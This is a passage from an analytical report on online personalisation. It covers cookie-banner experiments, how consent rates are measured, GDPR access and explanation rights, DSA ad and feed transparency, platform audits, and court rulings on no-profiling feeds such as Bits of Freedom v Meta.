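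Suppose a rejector has been in the study for a week and believes that closing a banner refuses cookies. With the published estimates, the formula predicts that she will press "refuse" on 37% of neutral banners and close 61%. If the first screen has no refuse button, it predicts that she will close 92%. On a site that treats a closed banner as consent, she expects an outcome worth 0 and gets one worth −4.96. The model uses her beliefs and the appeal of colour and position to predict what she clicks, but it values the result by what the website really does and leaves out colour and position.

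The researchers used time to convert utility into money. Opening the settings took people 4.07 seconds longer, so they set the cost of that step equal to the value of 4.07 seconds of a person's time on every site visited in a week. They worked out hourly pay from household income. For a household earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, they assumed $42 an hour, which puts the cost of the step at about $2.50 a week. The method overstates the value of each person's hour when two people earn that income between them.

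The table gives the result in dollars per user per week. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows mean anything.

| Rule | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse button hidden, closing accepts (common in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing refuses (the European norm) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
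| The same, and everyone knows it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
| Browser accepts everywhere, for everyone | 5.81 | 6.94 | 0.37 | 7.01 |
| Browser refuses everywhere, for everyone | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.03 | 5.24 |
| Each person chooses once in the browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

Among rules that keep the banners, the paper ranks a neutral banner that treats closing as acceptance above the European norm, by seven cents a week. It comes out ahead because most participants were willing to accept, but rejectors, the people consent law exists to protect, lose about a dollar. Restoring the refuse button brings a larger gain whichever default applies, since both neutral banners beat the common American one by more than 50 cents. The paper's description of its model reverses the survey's two beliefs about closing a banner, giving 52% as the share who expect acceptance. The results fit the survey's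 version, so this looks like a slip in the text.

Browser-level choice does far better than banners. A person answers once and the browser tells every site, as the Commission has proposed for the EU against the wishes of the member states. The average gain is $4.60 a week over common American practice and $3.74 over the best banner with correct beliefs. The model subtracts something for losing the ability to answer differently on different sites, then adds the time people no longer spend on banners. Refusing has a utility of 0, so in the row where browsers refuse for everyone, the whole $4.98 is saved time. Even that rule, which most participants would not have chosen for themselves, does better than any banner.

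The advantage of browser-level choice therefore depends on how much people value their time. According to Lin, the best banner would match browser-level choice only if people valued their time at $3.10 an hour. The averages in the table suggest a narrower margin. Without the $4.98 of saved time, browser-level choice is worth $1.65, a dollar less than the best banner, so about a fifth of the saving is needed to close the gap. If only one site in five asked for consent again in a given week, the average advantage would disappear. People who reject cookies would still gain, because a browser setting also spares them hidden buttons and misunderstood defaults. Lin's website puts the benefit of browser-level choice at 150% more than that of a ban on manipulative designs, but this percentage means little because the zero point is arbitrary.

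Jin (2026), an economist at the University of Maryland who discussed the paper at a Federal Trade Commission conference, said websites might get round a browser-level refusal with new pop-ups or by fingerprinting, which means recognising a device from its technical characteristics. The estimate does not account for this, because it assumes that a single answer is final. Jin said similar things happened after Apple made apps ask before tracking.

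At the end of the study, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer one browser setting to answering site by site, while 13.4% preferred to answer site by site. In the autumn of 2025 the researchers also surveyed 320 of their former participants, 471 other Americans and 471 people in the EU. Across the three groups, 73.3% rated a browser setting better than their favourite banner, and 95.3% preferred a banner with a refuse button to one without. The European answers resembled the American ones, but the survey recorded what people said they preferred, not what they did. The EU group was also younger and better educated than the EU population because the survey was in English. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment in Europe, where people have had years of practice at dismissing banners.

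### Three per cent or ninety

It is disputed how much of this clicking is real consent. noyb's *EU Member States (and Google) suddenly want to keep cookie banners* (June 2026) puts the share of people who want companies to track them at around 3% to 10%, depending on the study. noyb contrasts this with consent rates of up to 90% and blames dark patterns for the gap. Its earlier *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) gave a lower range for people's wishes, 0.16% to 7%. That report also quoted Dirk Freitag, the head of contentpass, which sells websites software for charging people who refuse tracking. He put ordinary consent rates at 65% to 85%, and the rate on sites that charge at 99%. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and noyb argues that a system is manipulative if its consent rate does not match people's true wishes.

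The two sides measure different things. noyb's percentages come from asking people whether they want or accept tracking, when saying yes doesn't get them access to an article. Consent rates come from people who wanted to read something but had to get past a banner first. Similarly, few bus passengers want to pay a fare, but nearly all of them do. noyb rejects this comparison because, in its view, a website may charge for its articles, but tracking walls charge people for keeping a right they already have.

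Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. For noyb's *'Pay or Okay' study* (2025), researchers asked people openly whether they agreed with companies collecting and analysing their data. About two in ten did, twice the top of the range noyb gave six months later. Offered a choice between paying and consenting, about nine in ten chose consent. When the researchers added advertising without tracking as a third option, seven in ten chose that. Few chose to pay, although not having to spend real money made that option more attractive than it would be in life. The study is good evidence that consent at a paywall mostly reflects unwillingness to pay, and that many people mind advertising much less than tracking.

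Consent rates vary just as much with the method of counting. The participants in the American experiment, with the same preferences throughout, could produce almost any rate in the industry's range. On the neutral banner in ordinary browsing, 61% of the people who saw it accepted. If a company leaves out the 22% who closed the banner, the rate is 78%. If it counts them as accepting, as most American sites do in practice, the rate is 83%. Without a refuse button, the same calculation gives 90%.

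A consent rate can also be low because the total includes visitors who never responded to the banner, as it does in the blogger Marko Saric's *Only 9% of visitors give GDPR consent to be tracked*. On a lifestyle site in the same test, one of the 774 people who opted in had made a detailed choice. About 44% of users agreed to tracking on Apple's phones in 2024, according to industry figures cited by Farronato and colleagues, but Apple words its question in a way that discourages agreement.

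| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10% | People who tell researchers that they want tracking | noyb |
| 9% | Consents as a share of all visitors, with or without an answer | Saric |
| About 20% | People who agree, when asked openly, to companies collecting and analysing their data | noyb's study |
| 44% | Users who agree to Apple's tracking question | Farronato and colleagues |
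| 61–65% | Acceptances on a neutral banner with a refuse button | Farronato and colleagues |
| 65–85% | Consent rates on ordinary banners, according to a seller of consent software | Freitag, in noyb's report |
| 99% or more | Consents where refusing costs money | noyb's report |

Dark patterns explain less of the gap than noyb suggests. When a banner made refusing as easy as accepting, 61% of American participants still accepted, and hiding the refuse button raised that by only five to eight percentage points. The participants had installed an extension that recorded their browsing in return for $7.50, so they may well mind tracking less than other people do. But the sample would have to be very unusual for that to explain the difference between 10% and 61%. Most of the gap must come from people allowing tracking they don't actively want.

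Today's consent rates depend a good deal on the setting in which sites ask, which weakens the advertising industry's argument that the rates simply record what people want. *Gone in one click* (2026), a report by Implement Consulting Group on browser-level consent in the EU, predicts that consent will fall when people get one broad choice between accepting and refusing, and that advertisers will lose €40 to €50 billion in revenue as a result. People may answer a general question more cautiously because no familiar website is asking, but that would still mean the setting affects their answer.

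Clicks seem to reflect preferences to some extent. Participants in the experiment accepted less often on adult, political and government sites than in online shops, and were 7 points more likely to accept on sites they normally visited. Differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between sites, so some people are fairly consistent in accepting and others in refusing. Participants who said they valued privacy highly were 7 points more likely to refuse, but this link is weak. In the 2025 survey, people rated control over who can see information about them at 4.38 out of 5 on average, and former participants in the experiment answered much like the rest, although most of their clicks had been acceptances.

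Habit and haste also explain some of the choices. Among people who accepted everything, 21.9% gave convenience as the reason, and one said it was "just easier to do so". Participants closed banners more often over the first days of the week-long study. The extension waited at least 10 minutes between banners for one group and at least 60 for the other, so the first group saw a banner on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. The two groups made similar choices, which counts against the idea that each additional banner wears people down. But a week may be too short to show that effect, or most participants may have formed their habits long before the study.

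Confusion affects refusals most. People explicitly refused on 14% of neutral banners in ordinary browsing. When Farronato and colleagues counted closed banners according to what each person believed closing meant, intended refusals came to 30% across all designs. On American sites, more than half of the people who thought they had refused may therefore have consented. The same calculation hardly changed the share of acceptances, so almost all the mistakes were by people who meant to refuse.

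Jin asked whether many people accept cookies because they fear the site will work badly if they refuse. The survey partly supports this, since 17.6% of acceptors said they wanted the site to function well. Strictly necessary cookies stay in place after a refusal, so in theory these people had little to fear. Few banners explain this, and a designer who wanted more acceptances would have no reason to.

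The most common reason for accepting, given by 38.6% of acceptors, was that they trusted the website. That is a sensible reason to let a site remember a shopping basket, but on many banners, accepting also gives consent to the site's advertising partners, and trust in the site is a poor reason to agree to that. Ines trusts the cookery site and has used its recipes for years, but she has never heard of most of the firms that her "accept all" covers.

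## Seeing the profile and the reasons behind ads and feeds

Under the GDPR, Ines can write to any of those firms and ask what it holds about her, whether or not she clicked "accept all". The DSA also requires online platforms to give reasons beside each advertisement and describe in their terms how they rank content, without users having to ask. An access request can show her the profile, and the reasons beside an advertisement concern the profile's effect. A cookie banner reveals very little about either.

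### What an access request brings back

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR list what a company must tell people unprompted, such as its purposes, its legal grounds and who receives the data. Most companies do this in a privacy notice with the same wording for everyone. Under Article 15, anyone can ask a company whether it uses data about them and, if it does, get a copy of that data, along with the purposes, the recipients, the planned storage period and the source of anything the company obtained elsewhere. The company has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. It cannot normally charge, and the person need not give a reason.

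Suppose Ines asks two companies for her data. The social network knows who she is because she has an account, and it refers her to a page where she can download an archive. This holds her posts, messages, searches and log-ins, and probably a list of interests used for advertising. The other company is an advertising firm on the cookery site's vendor list. It knows her only as a random number, and Article 11 of the GDPR does not oblige it to find out who she is. Ines can get round this by finding the cookie in her browser and including the number in her request, but few people know how to do that. If she has since cleared her cookies, the firm may still have the record, but she can no longer show that it is hers. Some people who answered the Commission's 2020 consultation had tried to contact advertisers directly, and Ruohonen quotes one answer that it is "impossible for users to trace them".

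The inferences a company draws about a person matter most for understanding personalisation, and they are the hardest part to get. European data protection authorities count the results of personalisation or recommendation among the data that a company must hand over. In 2022, California's attorney general similarly concluded that state law gives people a right to the inferences a business has drawn about them.

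The Austrian postal company, Österreichische Post, made inferences of this kind. From 2017 it ran an algorithm on social and demographic data to estimate which political parties Austrians favoured, for use in election advertising. One man, who had never told the company anything about his politics, learned that it had assigned him a high affinity for a party. He sued, saying the label had upset him and left him feeling exposed.

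Two rulings by the Court of Justice in 2023 strengthened the right to a copy. In January, in another case against the same company, the Court held that people can learn the names of the actual recipients of their data, not just a description such as "business customers", as long as the company can identify those recipients. In May, in a case about the credit agency CRIF, it held that the copy must reproduce all the data faithfully and intelligibly.

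Even so, a list of labels may explain little. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, studied Facebook's Ad Preferences page, where users could see, without making a formal request, the attributes Facebook had assigned to them. The page left out attributes from data brokers, companies that trade in personal data gathered from shops, surveys and public records. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that advertisers in the United States could choose from. Facebook dropped the brokers' categories later in 2018. The page also often omitted which of the user's actions had led to the attributes it did list, so someone who wanted Facebook to stop inferring an illness could not tell which habit to change.

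Software can also personalise without labels. Many recommender systems represent each user as a list of numbers, often several hundred, which they adjust as the user clicks and watches. Ines's list may lead the system to treat her much like other readers with coeliac disease, but no single number in it means "coeliac disease", so a copy of the list would tell her nothing. To make it intelligible, the company would have to analyse its model to work out what her numbers imply, which it may never have done for its own purposes.

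### The argument over a right to explanation

A person can know what data a company holds without knowing why it reached a particular decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. Where an exception applies, for example because a contract requires such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also requires the company to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for eight years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of one's own case.

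*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, argues that the GDPR requires companies to describe in general how a system works, but not to give the reasons for a particular decision. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding. The European Parliament wanted it in the binding text, but negotiators left it out of the final version. Wachter and her colleagues also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase, "the logic involved", as the right of access in Article 15. Companies must give the notices required by Articles 13 and 14 before they make any decision, so the paper argues that the phrase cannot refer to the reasons for one.

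In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it makes sense to the person who receives it and helps her use her other rights. Someone who does not know why a lender turned her down can hardly contest the refusal. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining a system can be separated so neatly from explaining its decisions. Suppose a scoring system deducts 40 points from anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. An applicant who knows that rule, and knows that the lender's records show she moved last spring, has an explanation of her own score.

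The Court of Justice addressed this in two cases, both about credit. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a German woman had been refused a loan and asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court read Article 22 broadly, treating an automated score as a decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on it in granting or refusing a contract. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it. The ruling left open how much the agency must explain.

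The Court answered that in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, as SCL reported in *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The operator relied on an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good, which made the refusal odd. She could not tell whether the agency had the wrong data, had weighed correct data strangely, or had supplied a score that the operator misread.

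The Court held that she could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must allow her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a small version of the alternative, the fourth item in the list. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind in 2017, partly because a company can give them without publishing its model.

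A company can no longer withhold information simply by invoking a trade secret, as SCHUFA had tried to do. It must submit the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The rulings support Selbst and Powles on the content of the right. The Court found it in Article 15, as they had, and did not need to treat the recital as binding. Wachter and her colleagues remain largely right about its limited reach, which is the bigger problem for personalisation. Both cases concerned decisions covered by Article 22, and choosing which video or advertisement to show next rarely affects someone as much as refusing them a loan. European authorities accept that most targeted advertising falls outside Article 22, though they say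 the article might cover high-interest loans repeatedly advertised to someone in financial difficulty. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which leaves room for a wider duty, but neither ruling establishes one. Ines therefore has a stronger claim to know why a phone company turned her down than why her feed is full of bread.

The pending reform would narrow access rights. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that also contains its plans for cookie banners. Companies can already refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Under the proposal, they could also refuse, or charge for, an access request from someone who abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. They would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive.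 At present the purpose does not matter. In 2023 the Court held that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. Companies complain that people use requests as leverage in disputes over jobs and money, and some do. But the proposed clause could also catch journalists and researchers who request their own data to study how a platform profiles people, depending on how authorities read "purposes other than the protection of their data". The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the proposal becomes law.

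### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Few people will send an access request, so the DSA puts some of the information where users will come across it. Article 26 requires online platforms to label each advertisement as such, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and give "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who sees it. Where users can change those parameters, the platform must also explain how. A newspaper that publishes its own articles is not an online platform, but Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the ad networks filling its advertising space are. On that reading, Article 26 also covers the advertisement for gluten-free bread beside Ines's article.

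Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" button in 2014, so researchers could test this kind of explanation well before the DSA. Andreou and colleagues persuaded 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements on their Facebook pages and the explanations behind the button. It collected 26,173 advertisements. The researchers then bought their own advertisements and aimed them at these participants, so they could compare the attributes they had selected with what Facebook told the recipients. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one participant.

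Facebook's ad explanations named at most one of the attributes an advertiser had selected. Facebook chose it by a fixed rule that favoured the most common attribute of a given type, which an advertiser could exploit. If a company targeted people interested in both a rare illness and Facebook itself, the explanation would mention only their interest in Facebook.

Most explanations also had a second part, which began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and suggested an age range, gender and location. Sometimes it suggested attributes the researchers had not selected. Andreou and colleagues call such explanations misleading, and use "incorrect" only for those that state outright an attribute the advertiser never used. A sample of 35 people is not enough to establish how common each fault was. But Facebook applied its rule to everyone, so one counterexample is enough to show that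 explanations were not always complete.

Even a complete list of the advertiser's choices would explain only part of why someone sees an advertisement. Pershan and McCrosky (2023), in *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act*, describe two layers of targeting. The advertiser picks a broad audience, such as women aged 18 to 25 who like gardening. The platform's software then uses all the data it has to predict who in that audience is most likely to click, and shows them the advertisement. The advertiser's choice is easy to disclose, but the platform's selection is much harder to explain, because its software can sort people by a characteristic that nobody recorded.

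They illustrate this with a platform that knows only how long its users' hair is. It shows an advertisement to a few people at random, finds that people with short hair click more, and then shows it mainly to them. Most of the audience will now be men, although the platform has no data on anyone's gender. Real platforms know far more than hair length, so they can sort people by ethnicity, religion or health in the same way. Pershan and McCrosky think it reasonable to count a characteristic as a "main parameter" if the advertisement goes primarily to people who share it, even if nobody intended this. To check for this, the platform would need data on that characteristic for at least a sample of its users. Explaining the selection more fully may require collecting more sensitive data.

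After the Facebook study, the platform came to decide more of who saw an advertisement, and the advertiser less. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes how Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024 and introduced a tool called Advantage+ audience. Advertisers who use it do not have to choose an audience, because Meta's software finds one from people's past purchases, browsing and reactions to advertisements, and from the behaviour of similar users. Meta made these changes partly under pressure from privacy measures, such as Apple's tracking question, and from American civil-rights settlements over discriminatory targeting. Measures meant to protect users therefore helped to remove the advertiser choices that explanations used to list.

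In early 2024 Castleman and Korolova asked 201 American Facebook users to send in the advertisements in their feeds and the explanations attached to them, in three rounds about a week apart. Many of the 3,868 advertisements were local, such as those for houses or events in a particular town. For 67% of the local advertisements, the explanation gave only generic criteria, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States, although one would expect it to mention the place or something the person had done. Another 17% named an interest and 16% an activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Advantage+ is the reason for the generic explanations, but they could not see which advertisers used it.

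The researchers also tested whether users could act on what they learned. Facebook lets people mark a topic "See less" and promises fewer advertisements about it. They asked a random half of the participants to do this for parenting or weight control, and 74 did. They also sent participants who had seen no related advertisements to the websites of companies like Pampers and WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta. The table shows the average share of related advertisements in each group, with loosely related ones counted as half.

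| Topic and group | Before | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no action | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, no action | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Castleman and Korolova found no significant difference between the groups and conclude that the control is ineffective, but "See less" may well have a modest effect. On both topics, the people who used it did better than the others, by 8.5 and 5.6 percentage points, though each person contributed at most 22 advertisements and the groups were too small to rule out chance. The control clearly does not make a topic disappear, and the explanations that came with the remaining advertisements were mostly generic, so they did not help users decide what to try next.

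### Reasons for a feed

For feeds, Article 27 of the DSA requires a more general explanation. A platform's terms must set out in plain language the main parameters of its recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options for changing those parameters, and the largest platforms must include a feed without profiling among the options. The description is the same for everyone, like a privacy notice, and the platform does not have to explain why Ines saw a particular post.

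Cooper and Chapman write in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* that the law does not define "main parameters" and that platforms have interpreted the term differently. They want platforms to disclose which data the system uses and how much weight it gives to each prediction. The weights can change the order of a feed. Suppose Ines's social network predicts a 20% chance that she will like one post and a 1% chance that she will comment on it. For another post, the chances are 5% and 4%. If a like counts 1 and a comment 10, the posts score 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so the post she is more likely to comment on ranks higher. If a comment counts only 3, the scores are 0.23 and 0.17, and the order reverses. A statement that the feed depends on how likely users are to like and comment on posts would be true in both cases, so Ines could not tell from it which of the two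 feeds she has.

Weights can't explain every system, because some use a neural network to produce the final score directly and have no short list of weights to publish. Cooper and Chapman therefore also ask for the results of design changes. Many platforms keep a "holdout group" of users whose accounts stay the same while everyone else gets a new design, and compare the two groups over time. If platforms reported these comparisons to regulators in aggregate, the regulators could see whether a change had left people more or less satisfied, whatever software the platform used.

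TikTok went further than Article 27 requires and gave reasons for recommending individual videos. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested these reasons with automated accounts, whose entire history they knew because they had scripted it. One account never posted a comment, yet TikTok's explanations for 34% of the videos recommended to it included "You commented on similar videos". Other reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country, appeared in every explanation and so could not explain why TikTok chose a particular video. Automated accounts are a poor guide to what ordinary users see, but they suit this test because the researchers did not have to rely on a person's memory of whether she had commented.

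*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier studies of the app's recommendations are hard to reproduce and that their findings often hold only for a short time. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found that explanatory features available during the original TikTok study had since disappeared.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to commission an independent audit every year and publish a report, but it is unclear whether these audits catch false or empty explanations. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. They compared how the auditors had checked three sets of rules: users' control over recommender systems, the ban on profiling minors for advertising, and the ban on targeting advertisements by profiling with sensitive data. They did not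 examine whether the platforms' explanations were true, and the passages they quote do not suggest that the auditors tested this systematically.

Auditors assessed the same duty on recommender controls very differently. EY wrote that it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings, and that the user's choices "influence the main parameters of the recommender system", but it did not report by how much. In two nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that a setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" on every modification of TikTok's recommenders during the period, so it could not tell whether the settings had worked throughout. TikTok received the negative conclusion, while the platforms whose auditors acknowledged no such limits passed. An auditor that admits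 what it could not test may therefore make its client look worse than one that tested less.

The auditors' checks on sensitive data covered only targeting by advertisers. YouTube's auditors noted that advertisers cannot select sensitive characteristics, and TikTok's noted that the system blocks ads containing forbidden keywords. For Meta, EY pointed to contracts that make the advertiser responsible for the data used in a campaign. None of these measures would detect software that has learned to show ads for gluten-free bread to people with coeliac disease without using the name of the illness.

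Solarova and colleagues blame the methods, which come from financial auditing. An accounting control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone changes it, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data. They also say auditors may be lenient with companies that pay them. They propose that auditors use simulated users, as the TikTok researchers did, though Solarova and colleagues develop such tools themselves. They saw only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than appears there. Their criticism of the published evidence still stands, because readers cannot check a test that the report does not describe.

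### What explanations do to people's behaviour

Platforms and advertisers have a commercial interest in how people react to explanations, and marketing researchers have studied these reactions. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) first asked 149 people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Facebook should use each of 30 targeting practices. On average, people were more comfortable with data from the site they were on (4.58) than with data from other sites (3.05), and with information they had stated themselves (4.08) than with information a company had inferred (3.11). Kim and colleagues compare the sharing of data between sites to friendship, where it is fine to tell two friends the same secret but not for one to pass it on to the other. The idea comes partly from Nissenbaum's work on norms of information flow.

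They then tested what happens when an explanation reveals an unpopular practice. In one experiment, 449 people browsed a list of films and then saw an advertisement for a fictitious online bookshop. Some saw no explanation, while others read that the advertisement was based on their clicks on the same site or on another site. Another 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an advertisement for an art gallery. Some saw no explanation, while others read that the advertisement was based on what they had stated or on what the researchers had inferred. Participants rated their interest in the advertised shop from 1 to 7.

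| Explanation beside the advertisement | Average interest |
|---|---|
| Bookshop: none | 3.87 |
| Bookshop: clicks on this site | 3.56 |
| Bookshop: clicks on another site | 2.83 |
| Gallery: none | 2.96 |
| Gallery: information the person stated | 3.10 |
| Gallery: information the company inferred | 2.52 |

Explanations that revealed tracking across sites or inference lowered interest, while the others did not differ significantly from giving no explanation. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to privacy concerns outweighing the appeal of a personal offer. They report the same estimate and margin of error for this mechanism in three separate studies, which looks like a copying mistake. That makes the mechanism less certain but does not affect the finding that interest dropped.

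Two field experiments measured real clicks on websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. On one site, with 9,079 users, the researchers changed the heading above some product suggestions from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The click rate on the suggestions rose from 9% to 10%, and spending on those products rose by more than a third. On the other site, with 1,862 users, the heading became "Recommended based on what you've shared with us". The click rate rose from 8% to 12%, but spending did not change significantly. Both headings described practices that people accept, on sites they had reason to trust. Neither experiment tested a heading that disclosed a sensitive inference, such as that the user was pregnant.

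A company that reads these results has a reason to explain its acceptable practices and keep quiet about the rest. It could tell Ines that a tent in her basket led to the sleeping bags, but it would lose sales by telling her that it had guessed her illness from her reading. Article 26 formally removes that choice, but a platform that decides for itself which parameters count as "main" keeps some of it. Users also have to click a button to see most explanations, whereas the experiments put the text in front of participants. In practice, explanations would therefore reduce sales much less and inform far fewer people.

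More recently, Won-Ki Moon and colleagues showed participants different versions of privacy policies and disclosures about behavioural advertising. They found that transparency did not necessarily build trust, according to the University of Florida's *Personalized Ads*.

Giving people control seems to reassure them more than giving them information, even when the control does not affect the advertisements. Tucker (2014), in *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, studied a charity's campaign for girls' education in East Africa, which reached 1.2 million Facebook users in 2010. The charity aimed its advertisements at graduates of 20 colleges and fans of 19 celebrities. It randomly varied whether the text named the college or celebrity, or made the same appeal in general terms. Halfway through the campaign, Facebook responded to press criticism by replacing some 170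 privacy options with a simple set of controls. The new controls covered what other users and outside apps could see, and did not change how Facebook selected or personalised advertisements.

Before the change, advertisements that named the college or celebrity did worse than the general ones. Afterwards, people were nearly twice as likely to click on them, while the response to the general version hardly changed. The increase was larger when the detail was rarer, such as a little-known celebrity, which fits the idea that people had found those advertisements intrusive. The evidence is limited because the 79 campaigns produced only 1,995 clicks in total, and because Facebook changed its settings for everyone at once, amid heavy press coverage, which left no comparison group without the new controls. Tucker checked for changes in news coverage, the number and mix of users, and the price of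 advertising, and the result held. If the result is right, people felt better about personalised advertising after gaining a control that did not affect that advertising.

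## Switches that turn personalisation off or down

A switch that turns personalisation off can show people the feed or advertisements they would see without it, which cookie banners and explanations do not. Ines could scroll through her social network, turn profiling off and scroll again. She would have to find the switch first, and how much she learned would then depend on what the company showed in place of the personalised feed.

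### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling for each of their recommender systems. One app usually has several, for example one for the home page, one for short videos and one for the comments under a post. Under Article 27(3), when a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose and change their preferred one at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the platform ranks the content. Article 25 bans dark patterns from platforms' interfaces.

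Article 38 still leaves companies a lot of freedom. They may keep the personalised feed as the default. They may also keep collecting data about users who switch away from it, because the article covers only how the recommender ranks content. The article does not specify what the other feed should contain, so sorting by date or by general popularity meets the definition. A date-ordered feed of the accounts Ines follows uses her list of accounts, but this is not profiling because the software does not use the list to evaluate or predict anything about her.

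The large services have made different choices about these switches. TikTok announced its own in August 2023. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, submitted its *Complaint against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) to the Belgian regulator. The complaint describes YouTube's and LinkedIn's switches as they stood in February 2026.

| Service | What users see after switching | Where they find the switch |
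|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Posts from accounts they follow, newest first | At the top of the feed in the Netherlands, often harder to find elsewhere |
| TikTok | Videos that are popular in their area and worldwide | In the settings |
| YouTube | An empty home page, with suggestions only beside a video they are playing | In the settings, by pausing the watch history |
| LinkedIn | The most recent posts first | At the top of the feed |

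Instagram's switch changes two things. The personalised feed mixes posts from accounts Ines follows with posts from strangers, and the chronological feed removes both the strangers' posts and the ranking. If the bread videos disappear, she cannot tell whether Instagram had moved them up because of her profile or had added them from accounts she doesn't follow. TikTok's switch keeps strangers' posts and only stops the software from using data about her interests, so it comes closer to showing what her profile contributes. YouTube's empty page shows her that the home page depends on her history, but not what YouTube would recommend to someone with no history.

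### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights campaign group, brought the leading case on these rules. It sued Meta in September 2025 after talks between their lawyers failed. It chose summary proceedings, in which a judge can order urgent measures before any full trial, because the Dutch parliamentary election was due on 29 October. According to Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from its summons, about 9.9 million people in the Netherlands use Facebook and 8.2 million use Instagram.

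Meta had offered chronological feeds since March 2022, but Bits of Freedom complained that users could hardly find them and could not keep them selected. Facebook put them on a separate page behind a menu. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo at the top, with no hint that other feeds existed. Users who switched were back on the personalised feed after closing the app, and had to return to it to read direct messages. In the comments, users had to choose date order again under every post. In its summons, Bits of Freedom also argued that the chronological feed looked like an inferior product, with fewer functions and a prominent arrow leading back to the personalised one.

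CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* describes, screen by screen, the Amsterdam District Court's findings in its ruling of 2 October 2025.

| Screen | How users could leave the profiled version | Accessible enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home page, iPhone and web | Open the menu at "For you" | Yes |
| Instagram home page, Android | Find the switch behind the logo | No |
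| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Find a switch behind a label or by swiping | No |
| Instagram comments | Open the menu at "For you" | Yes |
| Facebook home page | Go through a menu to another page | No |
| Facebook Reels | No option existed | No |
| Facebook comments | Change "Most relevant" to "Latest" | Yes |

The judge objected to the automatic reset on every kind of screen. Meta could not treat moving to another part of the app as a user's decision to turn profiling back on. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the judge's reasoning that making people choose again each time they open the app "leads to choice fatigue". For that reason, the reset broke the ban on dark patterns as well as Article 27(3).

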